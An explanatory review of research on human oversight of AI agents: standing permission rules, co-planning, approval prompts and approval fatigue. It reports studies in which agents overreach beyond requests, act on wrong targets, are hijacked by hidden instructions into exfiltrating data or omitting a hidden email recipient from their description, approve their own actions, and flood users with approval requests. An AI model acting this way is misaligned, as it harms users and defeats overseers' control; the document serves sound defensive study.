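So far the firm has written the rules. Yan tested whether people without a software background could protect themselves by writing their own. The analysis covers 113 American residents who worked outside the software industry and were recruited online in August 2026. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

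Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action. Another 44 had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

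People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with automated review 53.9%, and those with standing rules 39.6%. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the second didn't. The assistant completed most of the required actions in all three groups.

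Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. When Yan included the time people spent writing the rules, the total time was about 129 seconds with rules and 142 without, a difference too small to be reliable. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

The rules protected people so little because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach. "Never" rules stopped 31 of them, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who explicitly approved 133. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 acts that went ahead.

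The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each act of overreach.

| Action | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
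| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Undecided rules explain why this group gained little, but not why it did worse than people who had no rules. The total share of overreach that went ahead rose from 40% to 60%, along with the approval rate in the table. If strict participants had simply chosen "never" and left the relaxed ones to answer prompts, only the approval rate would have risen. The mix of prompts doesn't seem to be the cause either. Overreach made up about half the prompts under standing rules and seven in ten under automated review, where people approved less of it. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

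The categories were also too broad. "Spend money" covered both a $35 airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had requested. Choosing "never" would have blocked the ride, and choosing "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. But people also chose "ask" where a firm rule would have worked. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was not unreasonable, since they couldn't know in advance what would come up that day.

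The study has important limits. The day was fictional, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. An action counted as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. That doesn't explain every approval, because in 56 cases participants were asked to approve a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the 94 recruited before then. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, and four broad categories are a weak version of such rules.

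Yan suggests that software could turn repeated decisions into narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one person. For reversible actions, the agent could proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction would not have noticed the problem.

### How programmers set permissions

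Professional programmers describe firmer limits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. More than 80% were more willing to grant access when the agent ran in an isolated environment or when its access had clear bounds. But 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

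Of the professionals surveyed, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. Consumer agents such as Dots depend on the email access that most of these professionals refuse.

Their settings look less cautious. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some of these commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is effectively as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files, upload data or run any other command. It isn't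 clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had effectively allowed everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to stress them. But the numbers come from settings and usage, while Salerno and colleagues rely on volunteers' self-reports. Both can be accurate, because someone may sincerely object to broad access and still grant it to get their work done. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

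Broad permissions also let an agent do more than it was asked to do without breaking any rule. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Limiting its access to a single folder would have prevented this.

Yan's participants decided almost nothing in advance, while many programmers let the agent decide almost everything. Neither group wrote many narrow rules, such as one that lets Python run in a single folder without a network connection. Narrow rules take effort and some technical knowledge to write, so developers should probably supply them as defaults. Users would still need to edit them. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognized airlines, which doesn't suit a customer of a small specialist travel agency or someone who never wants to share a passport.

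### Loosening the rules as evidence accumulates

Permissions tend to widen by accident. Wang and colleagues observe that each click on "always allow" extends what the agent may do, and that the products offer no systematic way to narrow it again. Some researchers have proposed software that learns from a user's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. A month of approvals in the accounts inbox doesn't show that the agent is reliable unless someone checked that the payments were right.

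How much evidence is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, write the utility of an agent system as

U = V · S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of human involvement and C_e the cost of errors. The best level of human involvement is the one that makes U largest.

The six routine payments a day can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. A correct payment saves the firm $5 of work, and a wrong one loses $300. Checking a payment costs $1 of the bookkeeper's time and corrects half the errors. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, each payment is worth $1.95 on average without the check and $2.48 with it, so the firm should keep the check. If the agent gets 0.2% wrong, each payment is worth $4.39 without the check and $3.70 with it, so the check wastes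 money. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.66%.

The firm can't observe the true error rate, but it can estimate an upper limit. After n payments in a row without an error, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n, provided the payments are independent and conditions stay the same. To bring that limit below 0.66%, it needs about 460 correct payments in a row, which takes nearly four months at six per working day.

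When a mistaken payment would lose $20,000, checking it is worth the dollar it costs unless the agent's error rate is below about 0.01%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 correct payments, or 60 years at two a day. Large payments therefore stay under "ask" in the table, however well the agent performs.

The condition that nothing changes is hard to meet. Four months of honest invoices reveal little about how the agent would handle a good forgery. A new version of the underlying model also weakens the evidence, because the old version produced the record. The firm should therefore give each loosened rule a review date and tighten it again after an error. Not all designs make that possible. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

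### How far autonomy should go

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should never remove an agent's limits entirely. They rank agents in five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lower four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any constraints set in advance, and can cause a breach that no developer foresaw.

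This is their best reason, because a firm can't use the procedure above to sort actions that it can't list. They also see no clear benefit in giving up the last of human control. Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

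The argument depends on how the paper defines full autonomy. In one version of its scale, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents that most professional developers now use every week. The narrower version counts only agents that create and run code "beyond predefined constraints". This excludes a coding agent inside a well-built sandbox and is easier to defend. The paper draws its evidence from product descriptions and earlier literature, so it identifies plausible risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

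Supporters of full autonomy point to lower costs, greater speed and round-the-clock work. Their best argument is that a person can make the result worse. Human feedback is often inconsistent or wrong, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person lowered average performance when the AI was better than the person at the task.

Zou and colleagues partly accept that objection, but they want systems in which people and agents work together to come before autonomous ones. Their reasons are that language models still make things up, the law can't hold an agent accountable, and human instructions are often ambiguous. The last reason is the most durable, because even a better model can't supply a preference that the user never expressed. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. Zou and colleagues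 concede that the best level of human involvement will fall as AI improves, but Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control even over an AI that matches human abilities in general.

A third view is that an agent should earn its autonomy. Supervisors start with close control and relax approval requirements as the agent proves reliable, depending on how risky and how reversible each kind of action is. The best reason for this is that nobody can approve every step of a task with thousands of steps, so people would soon stop following a fixed rule that required it. The weakness, as the payments example shows, is that a track record can justify autonomy for frequent, low-stakes actions but builds up far too slowly for rare, high-stakes ones.

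All three positions would leave the bookkeeper in charge of $20,000 payments. They disagree about an agent with a long clean record and wide access, such as one that maintains a company's servers overnight. For such an agent, it helps to consider approvals separately from limits on what it can access or spend. Approval prompts take people's attention every day, so there is good reason to drop them once the evidence allows. A sandbox, a restricted credential or a spending cap takes little effort to keep in place, and it still works when the agent does something its record gave no reason to expect.

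## Agreeing on the task and the plan before work starts

Standing rules define which kinds of action the agent may take, but not what the bookkeeper wants done today. Suppose the bookkeeper types "clear the duplicates". The agent could archive repeated emails, remove invoices entered twice, merge two records for the same supplier, or cancel a payment due to go out twice. The firm's rules might permit all four, but the bookkeeper meant only one.

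People leave out details because they expect the listener to supply them. A colleague who has heard the bookkeeper complain about a supplier that sends every invoice twice knows which duplicates to clear. Researchers on teamwork call these shared knowledge and assumptions common ground. By the early 2000s, some of them were arguing that automation also needs common ground to work well with people, and that people and automation must be able to predict and redirect each other. Common ground goes out of date as circumstances change, so good teams keep updating it, as radio operators do when they say "roger" to confirm a message. An agent starts most tasks with very little common ground, and people find out what it has assumed only if it asks questions or shows its plan.

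### Agents often guess

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when part of a request is vague or missing. They took 48 computer tasks with checkable outcomes, such as setting folder permissions, and wrote versions that made vague or left out the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents that asked a question got no reply.

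| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents failed to finish when they weren't given a goal, which a user would notice. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual but broke the rules nearly every time. They weren't disobeying, since nobody had told them the rules, but breaking them can still harm the user, for example if an agent opens private files.

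Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about constraints. Agents' questions are therefore a poor safeguard against a rule the user forgot to mention. The researchers advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may access.

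In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents requests even closer to "Clear the duplicates", for routine jobs such as deleting old branches of a code base or cleaning out a cache. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 jobs, varying how clearly the request named the action and its target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared system. They switched off approval prompts. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent took action, depending on the agent and model, it acted on the wrong target, did more than the job required, or both. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main reason agents chose the wrong target. Agents were barely more reluctant to act when there were signs that a mistake would be widespread and permanent.

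In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask when unsure either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose instead a training method that teaches models when to ask and how to ask useful questions together.

Questions about the goal also lose their value quickly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld one piece of information from agents and supplied it at set points during the work. On the benchmark with the clearest results, agents that never learned the true goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it three-tenths of the way through raised it only to 50%. The paper concludes that information about which data to use stays valuable until about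 halfway. However, the difference by then was small, at 36% against 33% for agents that never got the information, and the groups were small too.

### Planning together, step by step

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, puts questions and discussion before the work, in a procedure its developers call co-planning. A lead model first checks whether the request is clear and, if it isn't, asks the user a specific question. It then drafts a plan as a list of steps in plain language, each with a title, some details and the name of the specialized agent or user who will carry it out. For a request to put recent research papers in a spreadsheet, the plan has a web-browsing agent find the papers and then a coding agent make the file.

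The user can add, delete or rewrite steps, ask for a new plan, or describe a change in a message. Nothing starts until the user presses "Accept" or types the word. During the work, the lead model keeps checking whether the plan still holds. If it doesn't, perhaps because a website is unreachable, the lead model drafts a new plan, which it can't start without the user's permission. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* acknowledges that editing a plan takes the user time up front, but argues that it can save much more time later and make success more likely.

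Planning together can help even when the request is clear. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can correct that step in seconds.

Plain-language steps are easier to read than code but less precise. A plan written as a Python program could express any procedure, including loops and exceptions, and a computer would carry it out exactly as written, but few bookkeepers could read it. Anyone can read "archive the duplicate invoices", but that step leaves the agent to decide what counts as a duplicate. Adding enough detail to settle this makes the plan longer, and people skim long plans.

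### "Clear the duplicates" as a plan

In the accounts inbox example, which is invented, the agent might first ask whether the bookkeeper means repeated emails, repeated invoices or suppliers entered twice. The bookkeeper replies that the problem is the list of unpaid invoices. The agent then proposes this plan.

| Step | Who does it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List unpaid invoices that share a supplier, invoice number and amount | Agent | Bills with the same amount but different numbers, such as monthly rent, are separate |
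| 2. Mark the later copy in each pair as the duplicate | Agent | The first copy is correct |
| 3. Decide what to do with pairs whose bank details differ | Bookkeeper | One copy may be a forgery |
| 4. Move the marked copies to the archive | Agent | "Clear" means archive, not delete |
| 5. Compare the total owed before and after | Agent | It should fall by exactly the value of the archived copies |

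The bookkeeper sees from the third column that the second assumption is wrong for one supplier, which resends an invoice whenever it corrects the due date, and changes step 2 to keep that supplier's later copy. Without that column, the bookkeeper would probably have accepted the plan unchanged. Step 5 gives both sides a test of success that they agreed on before either had a result to defend.

A plan can list only the assumptions that the agent recognizes as assumptions. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing agents' plans. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation, and another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". If the firm's owner has promised an auditor to leave every unpaid invoice in place until January, the bookkeeper won't find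 that promise in the table above.

### Sharing out the steps

Magentic-UI's developers told the lead model to involve the user as little as possible once work begins, so the user mostly does what the agents can't. In Cocoa, by contrast, a document editor for researchers (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), the agent proposes a plan and the user decides who does each step, using a switch beside it. Work pauses at each step assigned to the user. The user can correct the result of one step, such as a list of papers, before the next step uses it, and can rewrite the rest of the plan based on what has turned up so far.

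Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat window that ran on the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window, but their ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. They edited about a third of the 86 steps they completed. Most participants gave every step to the agent, some because time was short and others to see what it could do. Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and writing. One often kept the last step, on the project's main innovation, because "I don't trust the agent". These seven had volunteered to continue and may not be typical, but the change suggests that an hour in a laboratory is too short to learn which work people want to keep.

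The 12 people who tested Magentic-UI had only about an hour. At least seven edited a plan before work began, usually to add personal preferences that an agent was unlikely to guess. One called co-planning "my favorite part of the UI", and four said that the agent followed its plans faithfully.

Others were frustrated. Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. Three said the agent didn't adopt their changes, and one complained that "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Three thought it was excessive to ask for a change and then have to approve the revised plan. But five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, such as a question about budget before a restaurant recommendation, and two preferred to get all the questions at once.

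One participant admitted to being lenient about the plans because the system was new to them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that participant lacked epistemic access. A first-time user can press "Accept" without being able to picture what the agent will do next.

### Whether people judge plans well

Claude Code also presents plans for approval. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. It infers from this that people scrutinize plans more and click through permission prompts by habit.

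That may be right, but the numbers fit other explanations too. A plan contains many decisions, and users may reject it because they object to just one. If they objected to each decision independently 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without being any more careful. Users may also reject plans as an ordinary way to ask for revisions, whereas refusing a command halfway through a task interrupts the work. Or plans may be wrong more often, since the agent writes them when it knows least about the task. Anthropic doesn't report what users did after rejecting a plan or how many bad plans they accepted, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

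Felder and colleagues' interviews suggest that people may not read plans closely. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to catch problems later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. This makes sense for a programmer, who can discard bad code, but not for a bookkeeper whose agent sends payments, since those may be hard to reverse.

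A high rejection rate wouldn't show that people reject the right plans, either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning makes their trust more accurate. In the study, 248 people recruited online each worked through six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting an alarm. Three tasks came with a good plan and three with a flawed one. Of four groups of about 60 people, one could edit the plans, one could correct the agent's actions as it carried them out, one could do both and one could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted any other.

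Trust was well placed about half the time in all four groups (0.50 or 0.51). Someone who trusted all six original plans would score half, and most participants came close to doing that. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% judged a good plan correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged a flawed one correctly. Being able to edit a plan didn't make people better at telling good plans from flawed ones.

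One flawed plan put two currency trades in a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Some participants noticed this while editing the plan and split the step, which raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But edits lowered the average quality of all three good plans. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% among participants who couldn't intervene later, and from 89% to 82% among those who could. People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plans.

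The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now, and the participants were handling strangers' errands. A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers should be better at spotting a bad plan for the accounts inbox. But the main difficulty is that a flawed plan can look as orderly as a sound one, and that doesn't depend on the model being weak.

A better display may help. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that lets a developer challenge a plan's assumptions one by one, edit its parts and add tests that the result must pass. Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. They took longer with Waypoint and reported more control. Yan's experiment showed that a feeling of control is weak evidence, but the researchers also had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and checked whether the developers' own additions reached the finished code. With Waypoint,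 31 of 33 did, compared with 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. The numbers are small and the additions differed between the two conditions, but this is better evidence of control than a questionnaire.

### From an approved plan to actions

Even a good plan that someone has read carefully doesn't determine what the agent will do. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of the 717 attempts that started from a top-quality plan ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. He and colleagues point out that users can't tell how the agent will turn a step into an action, and suggest showing the expected action beside each step while people can still edit the plan.

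Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but they don't always follow plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents fixed software bugs, most of them with a plan in their instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change. The harness didn't enforce it. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left steps out or took them in the wrong order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures and improved the results. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so a supervisor who accepts a plan without reading it may make the results worse.

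In the accounts inbox, the agent could carry out step 1 incorrectly even though the bookkeeper approved a correct description of it. For example, if the agent compares invoice numbers but not suppliers, and two firms have each sent an invoice numbered 1182, it will archive one of them as a duplicate.

The firm can close part of this gap in software. After step 3, the agent could show the bookkeeper the exact invoices it intends to archive, and once the bookkeeper accepts the list, the harness could refuse to archive any others. The list would act as a narrow standing rule that expires when the task ends. The bookkeeper would still have to notice that one of the two invoices numbered 1182 doesn't belong on it.

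## Asking a person to approve single actions

An agent with a good plan can still get an individual payment or email wrong. With an approval gate, the harness carries out each of these actions only if a person agrees to it in an approval prompt. This is a very strong check in principle, since nothing happens until somebody decides. In practice, its protection depends on which actions need approval, what information the prompt includes, and whether the person still reads the prompts after seeing fifty of them.

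### Choosing which actions to stop

Magentic-UI uses what its developers call an action guard to decide which actions need the user's approval. The developers label actions as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a second model decides whether the "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, need approval.

The labels are quick and predictable, and text on a web page can't change them. But a label describes a type of action, and clicking "Next page" is the same type as clicking "Place order". The model is used to tell them apart, but it can prompt the user needlessly or fail to prompt when it should. A needless prompt takes a few seconds of the user's time, while a missing one means that nobody sees the action. Developers should therefore instruct the model to request approval when in doubt, at least until the extra prompts start to tire the user.

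Mozannar and colleagues tested 24 adversarial scenarios on Magentic-UI, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. The guard was not solely responsible, because the sandbox and a browser without saved logins also protected against the attacks.

Users disagreed about how often the guard should ask for approval. Six of the 12 people who tested the prototype saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two would have accepted some unnecessary prompts to avoid missing anything important. The testers who mentioned payments, emails or subscriptions wanted to approve them.

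Irreversibility is one of several reasons for an agent to stop and ask. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Labels don't help with ambiguity, since an agent can misread a request and then take only steps that look harmless.

Some commercial products are less selective about when they ask. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user about every action that had a permission setting. They found no way to grant approval in advance.

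### What the prompt has to show

Many prompts show only a command, so the person has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Showing every detail of the action may not be enough either, because the problem can lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only someone who knows where the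 file's contents came from can tell that the email breaks the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
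| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Without adding facts to the log, the consequence prompt stated in a couple of sentences what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, and linked to the evidence. People who saw it approved fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence prompt. With these fuller prompts, decisions took about twice as long as with the short description, and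 people found the work more demanding and refused a few more legitimate requests.

The prompt should also show whether someone can undo the action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners cared about whether actions could be undone and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

Suppose the accounts agent wants to change a supplier's bank details. A prompt that shows only the command might read "update_supplier(id=207, account=4471)". A better one, with invented details, would be:

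> Change the bank account for Hartley Paper? Today's 4 p.m. payment of $6,400 and all later payments will go to the new account. The request came from an email address this supplier has not used before. You can reverse the change without loss until 4 p.m.

A bookkeeper who has never read a line of code can judge that.

Software can determine an action's effects on files by trying the action before asking for approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that shows the approver a command and a report of its effects, then keeps the result only if the approver allows it. The approver in that system is a language model, but a person could use the same report. Software can't try out a real email or bank transfer this way, so approval prompts for those have to rely on a prediction of the effects.

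### Tying the approval to what runs

A person can read a prompt carefully and still get an action other than the one they approved. The agent may even answer the prompt itself. In a development version of Magentic-UI with its protections switched off, hidden instructions led the agent to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects people only if a hijacked agent cannot produce it and it is tied to the exact action that runs. European payment rules already require the second condition for the code a customer enters, which is tied to one amount and one payee and stops working if either changes.

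Agent software often fails to ensure that the action a person approves is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and similar systems for building or running agents, and could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. Three ensured it, one did so partly, and four let something other than the approved action run. In some of these, whoever resumed the paused agent could change the details after the person had approved the action.

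Their own design, ASU, puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. A payment would go through it like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed payment to the gateway, which stores it and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the payment changes.
2. The gateway writes the prompt from the stored payment and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
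3. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the agent can't reach.
4. The gateway makes the stored payment, once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different details, the gateway refuses.

The gateway has to write the approval prompt because a hijacked agent can leave out the harmful part of an action. In one example, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The hijacked agent adds a hidden copy to an outsider and omits it from an otherwise truthful description of the email. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the email. All 15 approved it based on the agent's description but refused it when they read the gateway's prompt, which listed both recipients. Across 23 attack examples, the gateway's prompt raised the models' catch rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16%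 of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text in the messages.

No people took part in these tests, so they don't show how often a bookkeeper would notice the extra recipient. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Despite the gateway's prompt, 54% of attacks succeeded when the agent's explanation was on screen, compared with 5% when it wasn't. The language models did equally well with or without the explanation. Until somebody tests this on people, leaving the explanation out seems safer.

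The separate phone made no measurable difference because none of the simulated attacks took over the screen of the user's computer. It is useful when an attacker does control the screen, or when the firm later has to prove who approved a payment.

An exact commitment also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending approval requests until somebody gives in. In five of the toolkits, a single turn of the model raised 20 pending approvals, and none of the seven mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test limited such requests. ASU has limits, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of simulated attempts.

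### Answers other than yes and no

Four of Magentic-UI's 12 testers asked for a third option besides approving or refusing an action. If a person refuses without saying what was wrong, the agent may try to reach the same result another way. In *Shall We Approve?*, every refusal comes with a reason, and the system tells the agent to choose a safer alternative instead of retrying the same operation in another form. A bookkeeper could also answer "pay this, but from the other account", which is quicker than refusing and starting again.

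People also want to approve more than one action at a time. "Always allow" lets them, but it usually permits far more than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that, in Yan's description, reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool being used and its details. With a system like this, the bookkeeper could allow emails to one auditor without allowing emails to everyone.

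Even a narrow permission for later actions makes each click matter more. ASU has an "allow similar" box that fixes the recipient and caps the amount and the number of uses. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. The box cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one click also approved later actions.

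### An experiment with a planted command

An approval gate can fail even without an attack if the person answering the prompts stops reading them. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts and that users turn into "OK-button machines".

To measure how attentively people review permission prompts, a researcher has to know which commands were dangerous. The approval rate alone can't show how often people approve without paying attention. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

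Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated reviewer, a second model that checks proposed actions, on the same commands.

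The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other cells of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

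| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the reviewer had both checked every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. The other 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

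Two independent checks would have done slightly better. Testers refused six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, but would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to catch these as any other command. The commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people too, which weakens the usual argument for a second check, that different checkers make different mistakes.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that the reviewer would become the default. The tasks were artificial, and testers with no stake in the code had little reason to stop a destructive command in a disposable test environment. Developers whose own work was at risk would probably refuse more. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer stopped safe commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked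 everything would have scored 100%.

The decline over a session is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

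### Why people did better in other experiments

In other experiments, people caught far more.

| Experiment | Bad requests among the prompts | Bad requests refused | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding testers | One in a session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | About 16 s |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | About 8 s |
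| Hossain and colleagues, consequence prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | About 33 s |

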